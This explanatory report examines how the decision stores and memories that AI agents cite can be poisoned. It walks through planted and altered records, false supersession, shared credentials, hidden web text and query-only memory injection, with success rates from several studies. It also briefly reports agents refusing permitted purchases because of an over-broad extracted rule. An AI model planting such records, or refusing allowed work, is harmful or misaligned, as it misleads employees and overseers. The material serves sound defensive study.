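# Tampering with the decision records that AI agents rely on

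## Decision records and the agents that rely on them

A decision record states what an organisation decided, who decided it, when, why, and whether the decision still holds. Organisations keep these records so that people who join later can learn why things are as they are. Organisations now also give the records to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that search files, call other software and carry out tasks in several steps. A decision store is a curated collection of decision records that agents search and cite. For example, when an employee asks whether a supplier may receive customer data, the agent looks up the company's decision and answers with a reference.

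An agent's answer can be no better than the records behind it. A tampered record is one that someone has invented, altered, deleted, falsely marked as replaced, or rolled back to an earlier version. An invented record is also called a planted record. An agent working from a store that contains tampered records can search, reason and cite its source properly and still report a decision that nobody made.

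### What a decision record contains

The form comes from software engineering. Michael Nygard coined the term "architecture decision record" in the software company Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He worried that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a puzzling past decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. He proposed recording each decision in a text file of one or two pages, with a title and four parts. The context describes the pressures on the team in neutral language. The decision gives the team's response in full sentences that begin "We will". The consequences cover all the effects of the decision, including unwelcome ones. The status is "proposed" until the stakeholders agree and "accepted" afterwards, and a later record can change it to "deprecated" or "superseded". Teams keep the files next to the code, number them in sequence and never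 reuse a number.

An invented company has 400 decision records. One of them, DR-112, dates from March 2025. The context is that staff send files of customer data to outside suppliers. The decision is that staff must encrypt every customer export, and one consequence is that suppliers have the extra work of managing keys. The status is "accepted", and the approver is the company's security board. Nygard's format has no field for an approver. A small team can tell who approved a decision from the version history and common knowledge, but a company-wide store needs the field.

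Four hundred decision records is a lot for an open-source project. *Context Matters* (Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar, 2026) assembled more than 4,500 architecture decision records from 750 public repositories, or about six per repository. Fewer than 2% of the repositories held more than 25. A company that pools decisions from many teams, on suppliers and security as well as code, could plausibly reach 400, though public repositories are weak evidence of how many records companies keep.

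When a team changes a decision, a new record supersedes the old one, which stays in the store but is no longer current. Nygard kept the old record because readers still benefit from knowing what the decision used to be. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide on Martin Fowler's website, gives a stricter rule that nobody reopens or edits a record after the team accepts it. The team instead writes a new record and links the old one to it, so that the log shows how long each decision governed the work. Under this rule, the status line is the only part of an accepted record that anyone may change. That line determines whether the decision still applies, so a person who can set it can retire a decision without changing its text.

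A record is canonical when the organisation has marked it as the authoritative version on its question. In a small team, a record that has been accepted and not replaced can be treated as canonical. In a large organisation, a proposal, the minutes of the meeting that discussed it and the approved decision may all be in one search index and use nearly the same words. The mark therefore also has to show who approved the record, from what date it applies, and to which parts of the business. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, argues in the context of regulated industries that a source can be relevant to a question without having authority over the answer. Because some person or program writes the canonical mark, it deserves only as much confidence as the controls on who may write it.

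### How an agent finds a record

Before each answer, a retrieval step usually selects some of the records in the store and gives the model only those. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model could in principle read the whole store every time instead.

Retrieval by text similarity uses an embedding model to turn each record into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software converts the question in the same way, compares its vector with that of every record, and returns the closest few records. A question about "sending client files to a vendor" therefore lands near DR-112, although the two share hardly a word. But the method measures only closeness of subject, so a superseded plan, a tentative idea and a binding decision on the same matter can score alike, as Bottino, Ferrero and colleagues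 (2026) complain in *Retrieval Is Not Enough*. Similarity search can also miss a rule that applies to everything, because such a rule does not resemble any particular request. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, saw this in a purchasing test. An employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, and the agent placed the request because the rule requiring a cost centre was in a finance policy whose wording was very different from "notebooks".

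A structured query instead selects records by their fields, for example those with status "accepted" and subject "customer exports" that were in force on 1 June 2025. The result is exact if the fields were filled in correctly. Dates need particular care because a decision may take effect on one day and enter the store on another. A "bitemporal" store keeps both dates, so an auditor can check both what was in force in June and what the store showed in June. *Quipu* (2026) describes a bitemporal store built as a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled links, from which an auditor can retrieve a policy as it stood when a decision was made. Sarker applies a structured filter before the similarity ranking. A document passes only if it applies in the right jurisdiction, was in effect at the time, belongs to a sufficiently authoritative class of source, and has no successor. The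 system then ranks the documents that pass. If none pass, it should report that it has no sufficient basis for an answer.

### Decision stores and their neighbours in 2026

*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that organisations revise decisions by writing new documents. A company that adopts a policy in spring, amends it in summer and drops it in autumn ends up with three documents on file, because nobody deletes the first two. The system stores each document whole as a row with five parts: the text, the author, the date, the embedding vector, and a state, which is the only part that can change afterwards. The state shows whether the row is active and which later row, if any, superseded it.

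When a question concerns a particular date, Mem++ first sets aside every row dated later. It then ranks the remaining rows in three separate lists, by shared words, by author tag and by vector similarity, and merges the lists with the formula

RRF(r) = Σ w_ℓ / (γ + rank_ℓ(r)),

where rank_ℓ(r) is the position of row r in list ℓ, w_ℓ is the weight of that list and γ is a smoothing constant. A high place in any list helps a row, and a high place in several helps it more. The best rows go to the answering model with their dates attached, and the software reserves three places for the most recent matches. The ranking ignores the supersession links. An outdated row competes on equal terms with a current one, and the model has to work out which version holds.

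The main test was OrgMemBench, a benchmark that Jack Gardner released in 2026. The version that Yehia and colleagues ran contains 443 dated documents from one fictional organisation, covering 18 months, and 73 questions on supersession, the provenance of decisions and contradictions, among other topics. With GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, Mem++ scored 57.6 out of 100 and plain RAG scored 55.0. On the supersession questions, they scored 67.7 and 66.1. No method reached 23 on questions that require a chain of justifications. The test involved no attacker, so these systems gave incomplete or wrong accounts of the organisation's decisions even when every document was genuine. The documents also had no author field, so the test did not cover the part of a decision record that identifies who decided.

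Yehia and colleagues also tried an optional step in which a language model groups similar documents, merges restatements and marks older conflicting versions as superseded. The score fell slightly, from 57.0 to 55.6 with a different answering model. This is weak evidence against supersession marks because the retrieval step never reads them.

Studies disagree on whether agents need retrieval at all. A model given the whole collection scored 17.8 on OrgMemBench, and zero on supersession. Bottino and colleagues got the opposite result in a pilot on synthetic company documents. Their system stores decisions, plans, hypotheses and open questions as different types of entry, treats a decision as stable until another supersedes it, and multiplies text similarity by a factor that depends on type and links. On one set of documents, it scored 0.56 on their quality scale, against 0.83 for a model that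 read everything but used 42 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process). The structured system was better at pointing out gaps in the company's knowledge, which it did in all ten runs on one question, compared with five for the full-text model. The two studies used different models and documents. A length limit may also account for part of the disagreement, because Yehia and colleagues mention that in another of their runs the answering model read only the first 40,000 characters.

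Kirchdorfer and colleagues, at the business-software firm SAP Signavio, built a shared memory of rules for agents that carry out office processes. Each entry, a "process atom", holds one rule with its source, the conditions under which it applies, the required action and the purpose. Software extracts candidate rules from company documents and compares them with the existing ones, and a human expert approves, edits or rejects the changes. The memory holds standing rules, so it is closely related to a decision store but not quite one. In the purchasing test, with nine synthetic documents and ten scenarios, agents with this memory followed company policy 88% of the time using GPT-4.1 and 95% using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures were 70% and 80% with similarity search over the documents, and 30% for both models with no documents. In some of the runs with the shared memory, the agent refused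 purchases that the policy allowed because the software had extracted a single rule with too broad a scope.

Sarker comes closest to a full specification of a decision record for AI-assisted work. The proposed "Decision Memory" is a versioned record with eleven fields:

- the circumstances of the case
- the model's recommendation
- the final decision
- the action taken
- the observed outcome
- the reason for any override
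- the supporting sources
- the jurisdiction and authority
- the versions of model, prompt, policy and workflow
- the accountable human
- the timestamps and effective dates

Keeping the recommendation separate from the final decision lets a later reader distinguish what a machine suggested from what the organisation adopted. Sarker supports the framework with formal argument and a simulation on synthetic data, but no organisation has yet tried it in practice.

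Agents also write records. *GADR* (2026) presents a group of agents that draft records in Nygard's format from meeting transcripts. In a study of five real meetings, the agents captured most of the decisions that experts had identified. Gupta and colleagues had models draft a new record from its title and found that three to five recent records from the same project were usually enough context. *Lore* (2026) proposes writing decisions for coding agents into commit messages, the notes that accompany each saved change to the code, because separate files go stale as the code changes. In *RELIC* (2026), Du, Zhang and colleagues let teams of coding agents propose their own working rules, which take effect after validation and approval and keep their history after retirement.

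### A planted record

In the invented company, an employee asks the agent whether the supplier Norvane may receive an unencrypted customer export. The agent retrieves DR-112 and answers: "No. DR-112, approved by the security board in March 2025, requires encryption for every customer export and contains no exception for Norvane." The answer is correct, and the employee can open DR-112 to check it.

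Then someone plants DR-287, using a number that an abandoned draft had left free.

| Field | DR-112 (genuine) | DR-287 (planted) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Decision | Encrypt every customer export | Encrypt every customer export, except those to Norvane |
| Approver | Security board | Security board, which never saw it |
| Relation | Replaced, if one believes DR-287 | "Supersedes DR-112" |
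| Decision actually taken? | Yes | No |

The employee repeats the question, and the agent now answers, "Yes. DR-287, approved by the security board in November 2025, supersedes DR-112 and exempts Norvane from the encryption requirement." Every part of this answer matches the store, and anyone who follows the citation will find an entry with a date, an approver and a reason.

The text of DR-112 is exactly as the board approved it. The supersession link causes the damage, and careful retrieval can make it worse. If the store's software accepts the link, a filter like Sarker's removes DR-112 as outdated and leaves DR-287 as the only candidate. A system like Mem++ would probably show the model both records, and the later date would then favour the false one.

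### Integrity, provenance and truth

A record has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. Its provenance is the documented history of who or what made it, what source it came from, and what changes were made to it. A decision record is true if the named people made the stated decision at the stated time, whether or not the decision was wise.

People easily confuse whether a record is unaltered, whether its stated origin is genuine, and whether it is true. Nobody has altered DR-287 since it was planted, so a check for later changes would find nothing wrong. Its stated origin is false, and an investigator could discover this if the store had kept a reliable trace of the account that created the entry. But good provenance does not guarantee truth. If a board secretary who is authorized to write records misremembers a vote, the resulting record is authentic and unaltered but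 false. Even a digital signature would only tie that record to the secretary. An anonymous note may describe the same vote accurately.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) distinguishes a stored item's trust label from the truth of its content. Some systems use such labels to record how far they trust the channel that an item came through. In the study's memory system, messages from the user get a trusted label, while web pages, tool output and entries from other agents get an untrusted one. A writer may choose a lower label than its own standing permits, but never a higher one. Software can assign these labels automatically because it does not need to know whether the content is true, which also means that a label cannot show whether it is.

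A detailed log may also be insufficient evidence of provenance. *Quipu* reports a run on DEMM-Bench, which tests whether a system's records are enough to reconstruct eight properties of a decision, including who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. The benchmark counts how often a system labels its evidence sufficient when a required property is missing. It targets what *Quipu* calls the container fallacy, the assumption that if a log exists, it must contain the evidence.

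### False facts, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

DR-287 contains no instruction to the agent, so it differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in content that the model will read. Karunanidhi gives the example of a stored note that lists a user's Spotify playlists as 15 when the user has 20. A filter for prompt injection can look for commands addressed to the model, but this false note has the same form as a true one, so the filter could reject it only if it already had the right number. The example comes from an assistant's memory of personal conversations, but the same reasoning applies to a decision store, because a filter that already had the security board's decision would not need DR-112. Restricting what untrusted text may cause an agent to do does not directly solve the problem either, because an agent that relies on DR-287 is doing its ordinary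 job.

Poisoning is the wider term for putting false content into data that an AI system will later use, including the data developers use to train a model. False content that a model learns in training becomes part of its parameters. It can then appear in answers without any citation, and deleting the original document does not remove it. A planted record, by contrast, does not change the model. If the company removes DR-287 and restores DR-112 as the current decision, the agent can answer correctly again the next time someone asks, unless a person or another agent has already copied the exemption into other records.

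## How false or altered decisions get into the store

The write path is the series of steps by which a record enters a decision store. DR-287, the false exemption for the supplier Norvane, entered as a new record. An attacker could get the same wrong answer from the agent by tampering with existing records instead, for instance by editing or removing DR-112. Which method an attacker uses depends mostly on what access they have.

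### Five kinds of tampering

Suppose that DR-112 replaced an earlier decision, DR-058, which in 2022 let suppliers receive unencrypted exports once they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Kind of tampering | Effect in the example | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a record | DR-287 appears, with an approval that the board never gave | Adding records, or influencing a person or program that adds them |
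| Altering a field | The scope of DR-112 shrinks from "every customer export" to "exports to new suppliers" | Editing existing records |
| Deleting a record | DR-112 disappears, and a search about customer exports finds no rule | Deleting records |
| Adding a false supersession | The text of DR-112 stays the same, but its status becomes "superseded" | Editing the status line, or adding a record if new records can retire old ones |
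| Restoring an old version | DR-058 becomes the current decision again | Editing supersession links, restoring a backup or resubmitting an old write |

DR-287 is an invented record that also carries a false supersession, and real cases would probably often mix kinds in this way.

An altered field is hard to notice because the record around it is genuine. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied a knowledge graph describing a large body of software. In one test, false fields in the entry for an existing piece of code said that it was protected against a common database attack and that the security team had reviewed it. Three models accepted the entry as true in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when they could also see the earlier version, because people often change such fields.

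A deleted decision leaves nothing to inspect. An agent with a filter like Sarker's should report that it has no basis for an answer, but a less careful agent might assume an action is allowed because it finds no rule against it.

False supersession and rollback both change which record is current. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) separates this from the question of where a piece of information came from. If S₀ is an original record, then

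current(S₀) = S₁ if a later record S₁ supersedes S₀, and S₀ otherwise.

An attacker can make S₁ current without changing S₀ by adding a false link, or make S₀ current again by removing a true one. In the second case, the restored record's text is entirely authentic.

Some stores create these links automatically. In the memory system of *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), each fact belongs to a named slot, and the last active entry in a slot replaces the older ones. If a decision store worked like this, with one slot for customer exports, anyone who could add a record could also retire DR-112. In *LEDGER* (2026), an update takes effect only if its source is at least as trusted as the source of the current value. This rule would stop a supplier's leaflet from replacing a board decision, but it would not stop DR-287 if the store accepted the approver field without checking it.

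### Insiders, stolen accounts and shared credentials

An employee with permission to write to the store can make most of these changes directly. Employees also know what a convincing record looks like. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) distinguishes internal attackers (employees, contractors and vendors) from outsiders who have only public information. Insiders know colleagues' names, current projects and who reports to whom. Whoever planted DR-287 had to know that the security board approves such exemptions and that an abandoned draft had left a number free. Someone using a stolen account could learn both by searching the store first.

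Software may have wider permissions than its users, so a list of the people allowed to write to a store may not show everyone who can. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues worked with a production graph of about 42 million entries, which agents queried through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The tools all used a shared database session with no separate permissions for each user, so any authenticated session could create, change or delete entries. The researchers added 19 false entries through the normal interface and then removed them all. The graph describes code rather than decisions, but the test is the closest evidence on write access in a working decision store, because the system was real and the writes succeeded.

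In the invented company, the same arrangement would mean that officially only the board secretary could add decisions, but every agent tool would connect through a database account that could add them too. Giving the tools read-only access removes this route.

Credentials also spread from one program to another. *Oracle Poisoning* mentions that local programs may pick up valid access tokens left by other programs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes agent systems that keep credentials in configuration files and environment variables (settings that a program passes on to the programs it starts), so every tool and sub-agent inherits them. *MalTool* (2026) gives examples of what a malicious tool could do from that position, including inserting and deleting records in an agent's knowledge base.

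An outsider with no account can try to persuade an authorised user to run a harmful database command, or compromise the software that feeds data into the store. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) assumes such an attacker is targeting a system that uses stored rules to make decisions about military missions. The attacker can add false rules through a compromised synchronisation process, an untrustworthy operator or the software supply chain, but cannot change existing rules, so invention is the only one of the five kinds of tampering directly available.

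### Documents, meetings and email

Many company search systems accept documents from any employee. If an agent searches these documents along with the approved decisions, a memo presented as a decision can reach the agent without anyone breaking into the store. In 2026 the security company Forcepoint warned that false internal procedures, security rules and approval chains could enter an agent's memory in this way. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* lists the sources Forcepoint had in mind, including shared documents, support tickets, chat messages, email footers and knowledge-base articles.

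Forcepoint showed that text invisible to human visitors on a web page could plant a false claim in a travel assistant's memory. The software that prepared the page for the model extracted hidden and visible text together as plain text, so the model could not distinguish them. The assistant saved the hidden claim as a useful fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel provider. This was a proof of concept, and an assistant's private memory usually has weaker controls than a store of approved decisions.

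A company can also let software automatically record decisions it finds in transcripts, tickets and email, as the *GADR* agents do with meetings. An attacker then only needs to get a sentence into something the software reads. An email from Norvane that describes the exemption as already agreed might be enough.

Torres and colleagues tested something similar on assistants that watch a user's inbox and calendar. The attacker sends a normal-looking message with hidden content, such as a false notice that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant automatically processes the message and saves what it learned. Across five agent designs and four models, the false content survived in memory about 98% of the time, and about 60% of the attacks later affected what the agent did. The survival rate is so high partly because such agents tend to keep nearly everything. It is a reason for concern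 about a store that accepts extracted records automatically, but probably a poor guide to one where a person checks every draft.

### How agents save false content

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, made the most systematic study of how outside content gets into an agent's long-term memory. They found four write channels:

- The agent reads an explicit instruction to save something, and obeys it.
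- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges that a piece of content qualifies.
- The software compresses a long session into a summary when space runs out or the session ends, and saves the summary.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable procedure.

Researchers traced the danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where instructions about what to save are vague and instructions for summarising do not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The other five are in the software around the model. It does not check entries the model has decided to save before saving them. Content from all sources shares one working space. An outsider can make a document long enough to trigger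 summarising while the false content is present. New procedures are not inspected. Agents that refine their own procedures build on a bad step once it has run without an error.

The researchers then built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases in settings such as email, web browsing and file handling. In each case, the agent first does a task that exposes it to false content, and a language model judges whether the content reached memory. In a later session, a related question tests whether the saved entry affects the agent's behaviour. The table gives both results for two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. "Used later" is the percentage of saved entries that affected the later session.

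| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
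| Harmful step in a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

The plausible false fact and the invented past success most resemble DR-287, because neither contains a command. Multiplying the two percentages gives the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish. For a false fact, this is about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw. For an invented success, it is 26% on HERMES and just under 4% on OpenClaw.

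Design choices explain much of the difference between the agents, which ran on the same model. HERMES saves more readily and loads its saved memory into the model's context at the start of each session. OpenClaw checks its memory only when the agent decides to search. An agent using a decision store also has to search, but it is supposed to do so whenever someone asks about a decision, so OpenClaw's low figures for later use may understate the risk.

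MPBench has other limits as a guide to decision stores. Dash and colleagues used a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, chat and web cases, they placed the false content beside the user's request in a block labelled as external data, and told the agent not to trust it. They also left out memory shared by several users, although decision stores are designed to be shared.

PromptArmor did best of four existing prompt injection detectors tested on the same attacks. It caught 68% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless examples. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained commands or other telltale patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 62%.

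Attackers can also exploit write-back, the saving of an agent's own output into the store, because agents may trust records that seem to be their own. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, forged records of safety checks from earlier steps in the logs where agents keep their past decisions and reasoning. Without defences, the attack worked in up to 100% of trials. It requires write access, which the researchers assume an attacker could get through a compromised plugin, a shared store or an insider.

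The forged entries named the agent as their source and were labeled "verified". The attacker could do this because whoever wrote an entry also filled in its label. If labels had depended on the channel an entry came through, as in Karunanidhi's study, an outsider could not have gotten a "verified" label through an untrusted channel.

### False records from ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants false records just by asking questions, without write access or hidden text. The target is an agent that saves past questions and its reasoning in a memory shared by all users, and looks up similar cases when a new question comes in.

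In one example, an attacker asks a hospital agent about patient A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to patient B's file. The agent reasons from this claim, and the software saves the exchange. The attacker repeats the question several times, shortening the claim each time, until a saved record contains a normal-looking question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent finds this record, copies its reasoning and returns B's prescription. User feedback determines which exchanges the agent keeps, and during the attack the attacker gives that feedback.

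The researchers tested agents for medical records, online shopping and general knowledge questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, they got 98.2% of the malicious records into memory, and the agents followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of cases.

Those results have not held up well in more realistic conditions. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama, because the agent mostly found the genuine records or followed their example.

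The attack's success rate rose again when the agent looked up ten records for each question instead of three, reaching 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Doubling the number of planted questions made no significant difference. The test used only one pair of patients and one target question, with 50 variants of the planted text, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though it makes sense that looking up more records would help the attack.

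Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with their millions of records, to be even harder to attack. A decision store may not get the same protection from its size. The genuine records helped protect against the attack because they concerned the same patient, but a well-kept decision store has only one canonical record on each question. DR-287 competes only with DR-112 and perhaps the record DR-112 replaced, no matter how many other decisions the company has made.

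MINJA depends on the agent saving its conversations where other users' agents will find them. A company can avoid that by keeping conversation memory separate from the decision store. Later work extends the attack to other kinds of shared memory. *ShadowMerge* (2026) describes an attacker with an ordinary account who gets a false relation into a shared knowledge graph without being able to see the graph or write to it directly.

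### Honest mistakes

A false decision record can arise without an attacker. Suppose the security board discussed an exemption for Norvane in November 2025 and postponed the decision. The minute-taker wrote only "Norvane exemption, Nov." A program or a tired colleague then turned the note into an accepted decision that supersedes DR-112. This record could match DR-287 in every field, and the agent would give the same answer.

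Automatic upkeep can also produce false supersessions. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a case in which software filed a permanent allergy under a person's current state of health. When the person caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy. In a company, a two-week exception for one project could replace a standing rule in the same way. *All-Mem* (2026) found few harmful edits by its own memory-maintenance software, but the common ones included merging related facts that should have stayed separate and treating an additional detail as a newer version. For example, a decision about where to keep encryption keys might replace the decision to encrypt.

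Summaries can also lose the conditions of a decision. *MemSecBench* (2026) has a category for statements that an agent applies outside the scope in which they were correct. If the board had exempted Norvane for a single test with made-up customer data, a summary that left out the test would wrongly record a general exemption.

A deleted record can return by accident. In a test for *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted an itinerary entry from an agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone. An entry reappeared after the system had been idle for 11 minutes. The researchers had left the source material in place, so the software could extract the same information again.

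Some security researchers now list mistakes and attacks together. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies of failures in agent systems and placed memory poisoning next to outdated memory, and knowledge-base poisoning next to facts that a model had made up. *MutMem* (2026) counts an honest person who signs a false statement by mistake as an adversary. Grouping them seems right for decision stores, because permission checks cannot catch an authorised writer's mistake.

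### How common attacks are

The best evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries, to plant promotional content in the memories of AI assistants. Typically, a website offered a button for summarising the page with AI. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made software for building such buttons is freely available.

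In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services company Conscia, said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from security researchers.

The two accounts are compatible, mainly because they concern different people. Every case Microsoft found involved a real business promoting itself, not criminals or hackers, while Kasabji was talking about attackers. Microsoft also counted attempts without measuring how many had worked. It noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours.

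The lack of known criminal cases is not very reassuring. Microsoft could count the promotional links because they passed through email in a recognisable form, but a false record inside a company's own store leaves no such trail. Kasabji points out that memory poisoning may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for security software to find. Microsoft's cases also show who might have a motive. Norvane is a legitimate business that would benefit from an exemption, much as those 31 companies would benefit from a recommendation.

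Neither Microsoft nor Kasabji describes an attack on a store of company decisions. When an organisation lets software write its decision records today, a false record is probably more likely to come from the software misunderstanding a meeting than from an attack, although nobody seems to have measured how often either happens.

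## From a tampered record to a cited answer

DR-287 does no harm while it sits in the store. Someone has to ask a question, and the record then has to pass through the read path, the steps by which a stored record reaches an agent. It may still not affect the answer, because the search may return other records, or the model may read DR-287 but base its answer on something else.

### One question, step by step

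An employee in sales asks the agent whether Norvane may have this month's customer export without encryption.

1. The agent turns the question into a search query. It may pass on the employee's words or shorten them to the main terms.
2. The search software compares the query with every record in the store and gives each record a score.
3. The software places the highest-scoring records, perhaps five of them, before the model along with the question.
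4. The model works out which records apply. DR-112 requires encryption for every customer export. DR-287 exempts Norvane and supersedes DR-112, so the exemption governs.
5. The model writes its answer, which is yes.
6. The model adds a reference to DR-287, because its instructions require a source for every statement about company policy.

Even without deliberate engineering, DR-287 has an advantage over DR-112 in the ranking because the question is about Norvane and, of the two, only DR-287 mentions that supplier. The purchasing agent that Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested missed a general finance rule for much the same reason, since the rule didn't resemble a request for notebooks. A planted exception for a named supplier will usually be closer to questions about that supplier than the general rule is.

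The model's reasoning about the two records is sound, because when a board narrows one of its own decisions, the later decision overrides the earlier one. To answer correctly, the model would have to treat DR-287 as unreliable, and nothing in the question or the other records gives it a reason to.

### Two conditions for success

Since Wei Zou and colleagues published the PoisonedRAG attack in 2024, researchers have described two conditions for attacks of this kind to succeed. The search must return the planted text, and that text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Each planted text in PoisonedRAG had one part that matched the question and another that made the false claim. With five such texts per question, the attack worked about 90% of the time, according to Karunanidhi.

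The two probabilities multiply:

P(attack succeeds) = P(the search returns the record) × P(the model adopts it, if returned).

A tampered record can affect an agent's answer only if it ranks high enough to reach the model and the model then uses it.

Deletion turns the first condition around, because an attacker who removes DR-112 wants the search to come back without it.

### Getting in front of the model

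Zou and colleagues tuned their texts to be retrieved. Karunanidhi tested what happens when an attacker makes almost no effort.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark for the long-term memory of chat assistants. The evidence for each question is somewhere in about 50 past conversations, which total roughly 115,000 tokens. The memory system stored every exchange between user and assistant as a separate entry, about 250 per question, and kept each question's entries apart from the others. For each question, it retrieved the 15 closest entries, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone or decline. On a sample of 120 questions, Claude scored 0.850.

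Next, another model received each question with its correct answer and wrote a plausible wrong answer. It also wrote three short exchanges that stated the wrong answer as fact and reused the question's main words. It did all this in a single pass, without testing the exchanges on the search software. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the collection, and accuracy fell to 0.300.

A false entry ranked first for all 120 questions. False entries filled 20% of the retrieved material, or three of 15 places, so all three false entries were normally retrieved. Because they reused the question's wording, their similarity scores were 0.32 higher than those of the genuine evidence, a large gap on a scale with a maximum of 1.

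Karunanidhi ran a variant with the same false entries, in which some of the harmless entries also carried an untrusted label but the ranking ignored all labels. The search returned genuine evidence for 99% of the questions, so Claude Sonnet 5 mostly had both the true and false versions, but its accuracy was still only 0.317. Losing the true entries therefore explains very little of the drop in accuracy.

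Some of those failures probably came from confusion, because Karunanidhi attributes only part of the lost accuracy to the model adopting the false answer. Even without an attack, retrieving 50 entries instead of 15 lowered the model's accuracy from 0.742 to 0.613 on questions that required facts from several conversations. If the agent gets confused about Norvane and declines to answer, the employee has to ask a colleague, but if it repeats the false exemption, customer data leaves the company unencrypted.

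Genuine records gave much better protection in the hospital test by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, where six records were enough to make the attack nearly fail. This is most likely because the hospital agent mostly found the genuine records, whereas in Karunanidhi's test the false entries always ranked highest.

A decision store differs from this set-up. Karunanidhi's attacker knew the exact questions and had three entries for each. Someone planting a decision record has to guess the questions, although questions about a supplier and customer data aren't hard to guess. True and false formal records also use similar language, so a planted one would gain less from its wording and more from naming the supplier. If the store selects records by their fields rather than by similarity, it selects DR-287 because its status is "accepted" and its subject is "customer exports".

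The test covered one memory system, one embedding model and one answering model. Karunanidhi's company makes the memory system, but that is little reason to doubt a result so unflattering to the product. A more determined attacker could presumably do better still. The system screened every entry before storing it and stopped none of the 360.

### A false record that explains the true one away

Karunanidhi's false entries contradicted the true ones. DR-287 is more subtle because it mentions DR-112 and accounts for it. Together the two records form one decision with a history, so a model that reads both has no contradiction to resolve.

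*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack built in this way, in which the attacker may plant only one document per question. The document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and then attributes the new answer to several authorities. In one example, the question is who played a certain role in a 1995 film. The planted text names the right actor, reports the discovery of studio contracts that corrected an old labelling error, and credits the role to another cast member.

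The researchers tested four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of three public question sets. The search returned five documents per question. A language model judged whether each answer had switched to the attacker's claim. Depending on the model, answers switched for 86% to 91% of questions on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA, and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO.

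The comparison attacks were PoisonedRAG with a single document, two versions of CorruptRAG (which labels the old answer as outdated), and AuthChain (which supplies a chain of evidence and an authority). The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

| Attack | What the planted document does | Planted document ranked first | Model gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Matches the question and asserts the false answer | 90% | 32% |
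| CorruptRAG, fixed template | Labels the old answer outdated | 85% | 47% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | Gives the same message in freer wording | 74% | 73% |
| AuthChain | Offers evidence and an authority | 65% | 83% |
| ToxicRAG | Explains why the answer changed and names several authorities | 47% | 88% |

The documents that ranked first most often were the least persuasive. ToxicRAG did best even though a planted document ranked first for fewer than half the questions, so a place among the five was evidently enough. The ranking column is only a rough guide to where the relevant planted document ranked, because it counts any planted document, including one written for a different question.

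On MS-MARCO, the first condition was harder to meet. A planted document reached the top five for only 66% of questions, so a question's own planted document appeared for at most 66%. The models gave the false answer for 61% to 63% of questions. Unless they sometimes produced it by chance, they gave it in at least 92% of the cases where that document appeared (0.61 / 0.66 ≈ 0.92).

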